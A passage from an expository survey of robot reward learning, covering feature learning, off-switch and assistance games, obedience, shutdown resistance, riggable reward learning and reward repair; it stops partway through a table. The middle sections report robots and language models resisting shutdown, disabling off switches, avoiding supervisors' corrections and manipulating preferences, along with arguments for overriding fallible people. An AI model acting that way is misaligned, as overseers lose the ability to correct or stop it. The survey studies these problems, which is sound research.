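This is the probability that state s has more of the feature than s′. In the notation of the journal version, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, training minimises

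L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ log [P(s ≻ s′) × P(s′ ≻ s)]

The first sum covers every pair of states from the same trace, with s the earlier one, and pushes the feature's value down along the trace. The second covers pairs of starting points and pairs of end points from different traces. It is smallest when both states in a pair have the same value, so it encourages all traces to start equally high and end equally low. The weight λ balances the two sums. If a trace can't run from the highest value to the lowest, the person can give percentages for its start and end.

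Each trace provides a lot of data. A trace with 31 states contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten such traces give 4,650, plus 90 pairs of matching ends. People never have to put a number on how close each position is to the laptop, a task they do unreliably.

When training ends, the robot adds the new feature to its reward function with a weight of zero. It then uses the push that set off the alarm to update that weight. The robot therefore learns what height is from the traces, and learns from the push that the person wants less of it.

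### Does the feature work where nobody taught it?

An expert taught six features to a real seven-joint arm, recording 20 traces for each of four features and 40 for each of the two hardest. The researchers tested the results on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the robot to learn distance from the table and from the laptop well. With traces for several laptop positions, it could also learn a feature that worked for a laptop in a new place. The network learned only the general shape of the hardest feature, which penalised being above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them.

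That feature improved when the network received only the nine coordinates it needed instead of 27. A full description of the scene would have taken 97 numbers, many of them redundant. With so little data, the network often relied on accidental patterns among them. Even with a reduced set, training on positions and orientations together worked poorly, so the researchers trained on one or the other.

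The researchers then gave the robot two features and had it learn a reward that also depended on a missing one. They compared the feature-learning method with a neural network that learned the reward from full demonstrations, with the two known features as extra inputs. The network received more recorded states, but its reward was less accurate at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations. Its error also varied widely with the choice of demonstrations and didn't steadily fall as their number grew. When the researchers planned paths between 100 new pairs of start and goal positions, the feature-learning method's paths were significantly better under the true reward.

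Novices did fairly well too. Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. When only one feature was missing, a robot using a novice's version learned a better reward than the network trained on an expert's demonstrations with the real arm. But when Bobu and colleagues built the whole reward from novice-taught features, it no longer reliably beat the network's.

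The participants knew which feature to teach because the researchers had told them. Someone who has just pushed a robot away may not know exactly what bothered them. Even if they do, "comfort" is hard to demonstrate by moving the robot's arm from a position with more of it to a position with less.

### Can pretrained models supply the features?

Language models already represent concepts such as height, fragility and personal space to some degree, so people may not need to teach them to the robot by hand. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, which uses a language model to check whether the robot's current features capture what a spoken or typed correction is about. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. For "keep the mug low", this could be one line that subtracts the table's height from the hand's.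 Demonstrations then determine the new feature's weight.

According to the paper, a feature set can also track irrelevant things, or the right thing at the wrong level of generality. If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add a feature for the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove a feature for an irrelevant bowl. In a simulated grid world, a method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when the correction required adding one, but 0.59 when it required broadening an existing feature.

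Code can only use what the robot measures, so a language model can't write a feature for a cracked cup if nothing in the robot's data reveals the crack. Models that judge camera images directly avoid some of the work of writing features. In *RoboReward* (2026), a benchmark for such models, vision-language models were far worse at rewarding robot behaviour than at working with images or text. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) criticises models trained on large robot datasets for misjudging scenes that look different but mean the same thing.

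*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best could rank whole attempts well enough to select or filter them. Their moment-by-moment scores were less trustworthy because they tracked how far the attempt had progressed more closely than whether the task's conditions held. No evaluator signalled when the camera view lacked the decisive evidence, so an evaluator could score an attempt without having seen that evidence, much as the robot with two features became sure about the laptop.

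Liang and colleagues also point out that a model that judges success can reject only the kinds of failure its negative examples cover. They cite a real-robot study by Tian and colleagues in which learned rewards gave too high a score to unsafe behaviour that human evaluators rejected. Pretraining widens the hypothesis space, but what a person cares about can still fall outside it.

### Recognising height isn't knowing that it matters

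Recognising everything in the room is not enough to determine what a particular person wants. A camera-based model may be able to measure exactly how high the mug is, but the instruction "put the mug on the table" does not indicate that the person wants it carried low. The robot has to get that information from another source, such as a push or a remark.

A pretrained model can guess what the person cares about, but when FLEX broadens "laptop" to "electronics", it goes beyond what the person has indicated. They may be happy for the robot to carry coffee over an old calculator. With a feature for electronics, the robot can represent both possibilities, and a correction near the calculator would help it choose between them.

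More features also mean more ways to explain each push. Suppose that every push raises or lowers each irrelevant feature at random. After five pushes, about one irrelevant feature in 16 will have moved in the same direction every time. A robot with three irrelevant features will probably have none that did, but one with 1,000 will have about 62, all as consistent as the feature the person cares about. Bringing the expected number below one would take 11 pushes. If features change together, as with the laptop and the cup, even 11 pushes may not be enough.

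A small hypothesis space therefore misses some preferences, but enlarging it means the robot needs more corrections and fits coincidences in the data. Robots that learn during a task usually have small spaces because people won't correct them hundreds of times. A reasonable compromise is to keep a few features in the reward function and let a pretrained model propose others when β is low under every candidate. Before adding a feature, the robot could ask "Is it the height?", and the person could answer in one word instead of pushing the robot ten more times.

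## Will the robot keep accepting corrections?

A robot can learn from a push, or from an answer to "Is it the height?", only if it lets people correct it. The mug arm yields because its engineers gave it a soft spring, not because yielding has a high expected reward. A robot with more options could stiffen its joints, ignore an order or take a route where nobody can reach it. If it always picks the option with the highest expected reward, it will accept a correction only when accepting has a higher expected reward than refusing.

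A robot that treats its written reward as the truth often scores better by refusing corrections. Under the engineer's original rule, the robot loses a point when a push sends the mug low, and it would keep that point by stiffening its joints.

### Why uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer

The incentive changes in an *assistance game*, the general form of the paperclip example, in which only the person knows the reward function that both players share. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define it formally. On each turn t the person acts, the robot sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward R that depends on the situation s, their two actions and the person's goal θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. Both players try to maximise

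E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, a_Hₜ, a_Rₜ; θ) ]

where γ is the discount. A push that costs a point under the engineer's rule may now gain points, because it is evidence about the θ that determines the robot's score.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this question to one decision by a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the person. It can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

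Suppose the action is worth +10 or −10 to the person, and the robot is 60% confident that it is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for someone who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good and could be bad. If U is the action's value, the gain from waiting is

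Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

Here that is the smaller of 6 and 4. The gain exists only because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to act. Uncertainty also helps here for the same reason. It made no difference to the robot that drove into the lava by maximising its average reward, because that robot had no chance to learn anything before it crossed.

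People also make mistakes. The last column below assumes a person who makes the wrong decision 20% of the time:

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for someone who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

At 95% confidence, the robot should override the fallible person. With these payoffs, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) at confidence p, and waiting for someone with an error rate of e is worth 10(p − e). Waiting beats acting only if p < 1 − e, so the robot defers only while its confidence is below the person's accuracy. A robot with no uncertainty would defer only to someone infallible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the robot estimates the person's preferences with a machine-learning model, and warns against models that ignore uncertainty.

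Overriding a person isn't always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The robot also defers more when a mistake would be worse. If the bad outcome above were worth −100, acting at 95% confidence would be worth 4.5 and waiting for the fallible person 6.6, and the robot would keep deferring until it was about 97.6% sure.

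An engineer might therefore want to make the robot doubt itself more than the evidence warrants, but this can reduce the payoff. If an action with the original payoffs is good 95% of the time but the robot believes the figure is 60%, it waits for the fallible person and earns 7.5 instead of 9. Too much confidence also reduces the payoff. A robot that believes 95% when the truth is 60% acts at once and earns 2 instead of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss from excess doubt grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

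The game also includes no penalty for taking up the person's attention. At 95% confidence, even a perfect judge improves the result by only half a point, so if the penalty for interrupting someone is larger than that, the robot should go ahead without asking.

### When disobeying serves the person

The off-switch game leaves the source of the robot's confidence unspecified. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), that confidence comes from a person's orders. The person gives an order at each step, and the robot updates its estimate of the reward before deciding whether to comply.

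Suppose someone has told the robot nine times to take the low path, and now tells it to take the high one. The robot began with even odds on whether height matters and assumes a β of 1. After these ten orders, it puts the odds that height matters at about 5,700 to 1, so it treats the latest order as a mistake and carries the mug low, which saves the person 3 points if height does matter.

Milli and colleagues prove that when the robot's model is correct, a robot that acts on its average estimate of the reward never does worse in expectation than one that follows every order, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by acting on its own estimate, although it takes longer to learn from such orders. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed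 only the orders that were actually best.

But perhaps the person asked for the high path because a candle is burning on the table, and the robot has no feature for flames. Its confidence then comes from a model that can't represent the reason for the order. When Milli and colleagues removed features from the robot's model, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more and still gained the full advantage in the end. A robot with a larger hypothesis space needs more corrections, but it errs on the side of obedience while it learns.

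They also propose a test for missing features. A robot that acts on the single best-fitting reward, with no prior, should obey the first order it receives if some reward it can represent would justify that order. The low path in the earlier three-path example fails this condition because it is longer than the path around the laptop and passes closer to the laptop. No penalties on length and closeness make it the best choice, so the robot would refuse the first order to take it.

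The robot therefore obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it checks whether the ordered action would be the best one under a reward fitted to that order alone. If too many orders fail this check, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, robots that ran the check did better than robots that skipped it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should favour obedience until their models are better.

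### Errors that no order can reveal

The trial period catches a mismatch between the orders and the robot's model. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers faults that make the robot misread the value of its actions whatever it learns about the person. (CIRL, for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong and the robot computes 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot then values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders, even if it is properly uncertain about θ and updates correctly on every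 order.

There is a 5% chance that the sign is wrong and θ is 1, in which case the person loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5, more than the 2 points the person can gain when everything goes well, so the person would be better off without the robot.

An off switch that the robot may choose to ignore doesn't help, since the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing under either value of θ. Carey then tries several repairs:

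- *Hard-wiring the robot to stop when told.* The person can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can find a way around the point where the switch works, the faulty one takes it.
- *Paying the robot a large reward for stopping.* The faulty robot now stops, but so does the working one, and nobody gets any use out of it.
- *Paying exactly what the robot would expect to earn by continuing.* This leaves the robot indifferent, so a trivial advantage is enough to tip it. It might avoid the switch because it can put the switch's parts to some other use.

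This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume that the robot's beliefs follow from a correct prior and a correct reward model. Carey objects that an off switch is meant for cases where such assumptions fail. A wrong prior does the same damage as a sign error. If the robot starts by assigning zero probability to an action being harmful, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero no matter how often people protest.

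### What happens when the robot has learned enough?

Even a robot without any faults eventually stops deferring. If the robot is 60% confident in an action and a person who errs 20% of the time approves it, the odds that the action is right rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 6, which is a confidence of about 86%. That is above the 80% threshold, so after a single approval the robot doesn't ask the next time the same choice comes up.

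If the 86% is accurate, the person should want this, because acting is now worth 7.1 and waiting is worth 6.6. The objection matters only when the robot's confidence is unjustified, which is also when people most need the switch.

A robot's uncertainty can persist because people's wishes change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that even a robot that knew someone's preferences exactly could lack a fact about the world that the person knows. A robot that allows for both possibilities will have reasons to keep asking. But an engineer has to design it to do so, and Carey doubts that anyone could represent every relevant uncertainty without mistakes. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that overrides everything else and is simple enough to verify. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a design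 is feasible within assistance games but doesn't provide one.

Engineers could also train robots directly to defer to humans. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an AI system whatever its goal. It discusses Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training could make deference stable, and adds that the training might not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

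In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the worry that agents will resist shutdown needs more support. A theorem by Elliott Thornley shows that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural responses reject this assumption, since an agent's preferences can depend on whether someone has objected. For example, a dog may want to eat something disgusting but drop it when asked. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions for keeping agents easy to shut down considerably reduce the agents' performance.

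The experiments Thorstad reviews involve language models rather than robots. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Instructing them to comply almost eliminated the resistance in two of them, but the third, Grok 4, still resisted 72% of the time. Google DeepMind researchers later found that three leading models complied every time when told exactly how to shut down. These results suggest that a model's response to an unclear request can look like resistance. They don't test the theory of deference, because nobody had designed the models to treat a shutdown as evidence about what people want.

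### When the person and the robot know different things

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove that assumption. In their example, someone wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely:

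| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does best if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, which is worth 1.75. Under this policy, the assistant sometimes bypasses the person, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

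Letting the assistant say which kind of code it has would solve this case, because the person could then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can report everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. But in some games, telling the person more, telling the robot less, or allowing only a limited message makes the robot defer less often, even though more information or communication never lowers the expected reward.

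*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which an assistance-game robot never keeps running when an attentive person would tell it to stop. Two of these conditions are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the person has observed. A robot arm with a camera beside it won't always know what the person has observed, for example if the person has just felt that the table is wet.

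The robot may also be able to learn from sources other than the person. Suppose the robot that is 60% confident could settle the question by running its own test. Waiting for the person who errs 20% of the time is worth 4, but disabling the switch, running the test and then deciding is worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *The Veto Variable* concludes that deference depends on a system's sources of information as well as its uncertainty.

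### When no action can change the robot's mind

A robot that can learn from corrections may still be impossible to correct in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. They have stacked two blocks and have two left, which can complete either a wide shape or a tall one. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the wide shape, but the robot assigns only a 20% probability to that goal.

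The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape could have started with either block, so the robot assumes they would have placed this one half the time. Its new probability for the wide shape is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%

The robot still expects the tall shape and puts the last block on top. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have added one at the side and built the same shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that the person wants the tall shape, no move the person makes on that turn will stop it from building one. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because a perfectly rational person who wanted the tall shape would also have had two equally good moves.

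They address this by having the robot assume that people choose actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have put their block on top, because that makes the robot's next move obvious. The robot therefore takes a block at the side as a sign of the wide shape, and the probability it assigns to that shape approaches 100% as it assumes the person is more rational. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy if every goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person.

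Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested this by calculation, without human participants. Someone who wants the tall shape but isn't thinking about what their move signals to the robot might well put the first block at the side and get the wide shape. They accept that the person may not be teaching, but argue that the robot at least responds more to what people do. That responsiveness may be worth an occasional misunderstanding when someone is trying to stop a robot.

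### When the robot can influence what it learns

In the cases so far, the robot has resisted corrections, or failed to understand them, because it was sure of its objective. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate problem. A robot scored by the reward function it has learned by the end of a task may gain by influencing what it learns.

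Suppose the arm can carry a mug either past a supervisor or along a route out of the supervisor's reach. On the near route, the supervisor will certainly push the mug down at the start, so the robot adopts the rule that penalises height. On the far route, nobody touches the arm, so it keeps the engineer's rule and carries the mug high.

| Route | Engineer's rule | Supervisor's rule | Rule the robot ends up with | Robot's own score |
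|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, mug low, 6 seconds | −6 | −7 | Supervisor's | −7 |
| Far, mug high, 6.5 seconds | −6.5 | −11.5 | Engineer's | −6.5 |

The robot takes the far route, even though it is worse under both rules, because doing so keeps the more lenient rule in force. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

They define a learning process as *riggable* if the robot's choice of policy changes the average reward function it can expect to learn. The process above is riggable, since the near route leads to one rule and the far route to the other. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function is a fact about the world that the robot can only discover:

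P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history)

The sum is over the possible ways the world could be, and the robot's actions affect only how much it learns. An uninfluenceable version of the arm would score trips by the rule the supervisor wants. It already knows that rule, so the far trip scores −11.5 even if nobody can reach the arm, and the arm takes the near route.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. In one example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can switch to being rewarded when its opponent wins. The reward is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable, but the program will make the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

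Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid. An agent could collect money, worth 10 if its correct career was banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if it was medicine, and each move cost 0.1. It could also ask a parent which career was correct. When both parents would have said medicine, the agent learned to take the money without asking. This left its career formally undecided, so it scored 4.9 by its own estimate but −0.1 by the correct reward. When the mother would have said banking and the father medicine, the agent went out of its way to ask the mother, though it could already predict her answer.

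The mug arm of Bajcsy and colleagues can't choose a route to escape a push, because it plans as if no more were coming. A robot that anticipated more pushes could. RLIF gives its robots a more direct incentive to avoid correction, since they lose a point for every intervention and staying out of reach is one way to prevent interventions.

One remedy is to score the robot by a reward that its actions can't affect, such as the rule the supervisor would have taught if the arm had passed within reach. Armstrong and colleagues show that such a counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. On the grid, agents built this way asked only when they needed the answer. But engineers must decide in advance what counts as asking and whose answer counts. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while the robot is running to be riggable, and corrections are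 useful in large part because people can modify the process.

### Preferences that respond to the robot

In that example, the supervisor's wishes were fixed, and the robot influenced only what it heard about them. A robot might also change the wishes themselves, which Carroll and colleagues study. Suppose the arm carries mugs high for months without dropping one, and its owner gets used to it and stops pushing. If the robot's score depends on the owner's final preference, it has gained by wearing down their resistance. Scoring the robot on what the owner would have wanted without it removes that incentive. But such a score also doesn't count changes of mind that the owner has good reason for, such as having seen that the arm never drops anything.

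Recent theory covers changing preferences, with one important restriction. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the person's preference may change each round. The person and the robot start without a shared code, so they have to learn what the person's actions mean while trying to earn reward. Earlier algorithms, including one by Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), worked well in experiments but had no guarantee of optimality.

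The new algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a loss that grows more slowly than T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

The guarantee holds only if the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning can fail if each preference may depend on earlier rounds. In their example, there are three possible preferences, the person has two signals, and the robot scores a point for guessing the preference. A fixed code for the two most common preferences would succeed in at least two-thirds of the rounds. An opponent who chooses each new preference after watching the earlier play can hold the learners to half, so over T rounds they fall at least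 T/6 points behind the fixed code. The guarantee also doesn't cover a person whose tastes drift as they live with a robot, because their preferences depend on what the robot has done. The robot may still do much better with that person than with an opponent who picks the worst case.

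## How can a written reward and human corrections be combined?

An engineer's written reward applies to every trip a robot makes, but it leaves out whatever the engineer forgot. When someone pushes the robot to correct it, the push can reveal an omission, but it comes from one person in one place and may have several explanations. If the robot treats both the written reward and the push as evidence about the same true reward, each can make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

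### One belief from several sources

In reward-rational choice, the framework of Jeon and colleagues, each kind of feedback i has its own set of options Cᵢ, mapping ψᵢ from options to robot trajectories, and rationality parameter βᵢ. If the pieces of feedback c₁, c₂, … are independent given the true reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities:

P(c₁, c₂, … | θ) = Π [ exp(βᵢ × R(ψᵢ(cᵢ); θ)) / Σ exp(βᵢ × R(ψᵢ(c); θ)) ]

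The sum runs over the options c in Cᵢ. A written reward also fits the formula if the robot treats it as evidence in the way Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed. An engineer who thinks people are better at comparing two motions than at pushing a heavy arm can give comparisons a higher β than pushes.

Suppose the robot arm carrying the mug considers three hypotheses: the person wants it to avoid the laptop, the cup or neither. The engineer's reward has no term for either object, but this is only weak evidence that neither matters, because the engineer may have tested the arm only on bare desks. Someone then demonstrates a path that passes somewhat farther from the laptop than from the cup, and later pushes the arm away from both.

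| | Avoid the laptop | Avoid the cup | Avoid neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior from the written reward | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the demonstration | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the correction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| Posterior | 57% | 34% | 9% |

The products add up to 0.14, and dividing each by that total gives the last row. With the demonstration alone, "neither" would still be the most likely answer at 43%. With the correction alone, the laptop and the cup would be tied at 42%. Together, they make it likely that one of the objects matters and that it is the laptop, but the 34% chance that it is the cup is large enough that the arm should avoid both objects or ask.

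Multiplying is reasonable when an engineer collects demonstrations first and corrections later. But if people can choose which kind of feedback to give, their choice is also evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid with lava, watched by a person who could either correct its path or switch it off. On one map, every possible correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was strong evidence that lava was bad. On another, the person corrected the robot instead of switching it off, which showed that reaching the goal was important.

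A robot that used this extra evidence performed better on new maps when the simulated person chose the type of feedback carefully. When the person chose at random, a robot that assumed the choice was careful had high regret. A real person who hits the off switch in a panic may not have considered the alternatives, so a robot should be cautious about what it infers from that choice.

### When the sources share a blind spot

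Suppose the person in the example cares about neither object, but is keeping the mug away from a power cable that runs behind the laptop. The robot has no hypothesis about cables, so five more demonstrations like the first would raise the probability it assigns to "avoid the laptop" to 95%. If someone then moved the laptop to another desk, the arm would carry coffee over the cable. The extra demonstrations would make the robot more confident in a wrong explanation because its list of hypotheses doesn't include the right one.

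In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey observed this effect in DemPref, an earlier method by Bıyık, Losey and others. DemPref roughly estimates the reward weights from demonstrations, then refines the estimate by asking people to choose between two motions at a time. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people, who each gave one demonstration and answered ten questions. With all three relevant features, DemPref did better than Mehta and Losey's new method. When they removed one feature, DemPref's regret rose as it received more answers, because it interpreted every answer as being about the two remaining features.

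Combining different kinds of feedback helps more when an error affects only one of them. Mehta and Losey give the example of a person who can't reach the far side of a table, so all their demonstrations stop short. The same person can still watch two motions that reach the far side and choose the better one. Mehta and Losey suggest that a robot could learn which kinds of feedback are biased and which are reliable, but leave this to future work.

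### Learning from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

DemPref collects demonstrations before comparisons, and a study by Jeon and colleagues gives this order some support. They let a simulated robot request whichever of the two should rule out more candidate rewards. The robot did best by requesting demonstrations first, when it had little information about the reward, and comparisons later, to settle the details.

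Jeon and colleagues also worked through an example that starts from a written reward. A robot arm had to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. The written reward produced the right paths in two training environments, but so did many other candidate rewards, and some of those led to bad paths in two new environments. After one improved path and one comparison, every remaining candidate gave the right path in all four environments. The researchers chose the answers themselves to match a known true reward, so the example shows that the method can work but doesn't show how much feedback real people would have to give.

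Mehta and Losey avoid a fixed list of features by training neural networks to score each state directly. The robot makes slightly distorted copies of every demonstration and learns to score the original above the copies. A correction has to score above its distorted copies and above the stretch of motion it replaced. When a person ranks two of the robot's motions, the preferred one has to score higher. The number of comparisons generated from each source determines how much that source counts.

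In one experiment, 15 simulated people taught a seven-joint arm to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop. Every version of the robot received six inputs. The version that got two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings had significantly lower regret than versions that got only one or two of these kinds of input. It also did about as well as a Bayesian method that was based on Jeon and colleagues' framework and had all the relevant features from the start.

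Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm one of three tasks. The combined method had lower regret than two of the three alternatives on two tasks, and lower regret than all three when the task was to keep away from the person. Participants rated it the best learner, but they didn't find it significantly easier to teach or significantly prefer using several kinds of feedback. The alternatives also used different learning algorithms, so the simulation provides better evidence for mixing feedback.

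### Asking the designer about bad options

Designers can also give more evidence about a written reward. Inverse reward design uses only the one reward the designer chooses, so it reveals little about how the designer would rank worse behaviour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) instead has the robot ask the designer a series of smaller questions.

In one example, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She writes a reward that penalises price and layovers, and uses it to train a program to buy her tickets. In training, the program picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Later, the program buys her an overnight flight.

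With the new method, the program would have asked her to choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but choosing the second shows that she dislikes flying overnight. A series of small questions like this can reveal more than asking her to name the best reward. If there are ten possible rewards, naming the best one gives one of ten answers, while enough pairwise choices can reveal any of about 3.6 million complete rankings.

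Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choosing flights with 20 features and on navigating a grid with 20 objects, with 20 questions per experiment. After as few as five questions, even small sets of rewards chosen at random led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Carefully chosen sets did better still. The simulated designers answered according to the same model the robot used to interpret their answers, which real designers won't do. People may also struggle to choose between two rewards that lead to very different kinds of bad behaviour, so Mindermann and colleagues also let the designer adjust a few weights while the robot holds the others fixed.

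However, the questions all concern the training environment. If it contained no overnight flights, the robot would buy the same ticket under two rewards that differed only in how they scored such flights, and Alice's answer could not distinguish between them. He and Dragan's search for new environments addresses that problem, so the two methods could complement each other.

### Repairing the written reward

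Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn only a correction to it:

R_repaired = R_written + g

Here g is a neural network that assigns a correction to each step the robot takes. If the written reward is mostly right, g should be simpler than a whole reward and need less data. Their method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair*, repeats four steps:

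1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect trajectories from that policy and from a *reference policy*, such as one the operator already uses.
3. Ask a person which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Fit g to all the answers so far.

The reference policy doesn't have to be good. It serves as a contrast that shows what is wrong with the behaviour the written reward produces.

The answers alone don't determine g. Under the engineer's original rule, the high path for the mug scores −5 and the low path −6, but the person prefers the low path. The robot could fix the ranking by raising the low path's score or by lowering the high path's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering, because written rewards often go wrong by scoring some bad behaviour too highly. They choose the g that minimises

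L_pref + λ₁ × average of [g(ξ₁)² + g(ξ₂)²] + λ₂ × average of g(ξ_preferred)²

L_pref is large when the repaired reward predicts people's answers badly. The first average discourages changes to the reward on pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. The second discourages changes to the reward of the preferred trajectory in pairs that the written reward ranked wrongly. In the mug example, g might be −5 for the high path and 0 for the low one, which gives totals of −10 and −6. With β at 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the low path rises from 27% to 98%. Both weights λ shrink over time, so the robot can still raise scores if the evidence requires it.

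Without the two extra terms, the method was less stable and performed worse, because it learned to reward the reference policy's mediocre actions when they were merely better than the alternative.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated problems with faulty rewards. In one, a reward for average traffic speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp. In another, a reward that put too much weight on the cost of treatment led an insulin controller to harm the patient's health. Repair matched or beat every rival by the end of training on all four. It did better than a method that used only the written reward and kept the policy close to the reference. It also needed fewer answers than learning a reward from scratch, and was more stable on most of the problems.

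Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes the answers contain no errors. In the experiments, simulated people gave all the answers by comparing complete trajectories.

Pushing the arm in the mug example also produces a pair of trajectories, the planned one and the corrected one, so corrections could in principle supply the data, though bad corrections would then distort g. Each round involves training a new policy, so the method is better suited to repairs between periods of use than to changes during a movement.

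### How much does each source contribute?

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for robots. The method adds a learned correction to a starting reward, which can come from an engineer, a language model or demonstrations. On two simulated tasks, starting rewards alone led to success rates of at most 60%, while the combination reached 100%. The combination still reached 100% when the researchers reversed the sign of the starting reward, because the learned correction cancelled it.

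The starting reward also protects against wrong answers. On a simulated button-pressing task, some of the comparisons the robot learned from were wrong:

| Share of wrong answers | Comparisons alone | With an engineer's reward | With a language model's reward | With a reward learned from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
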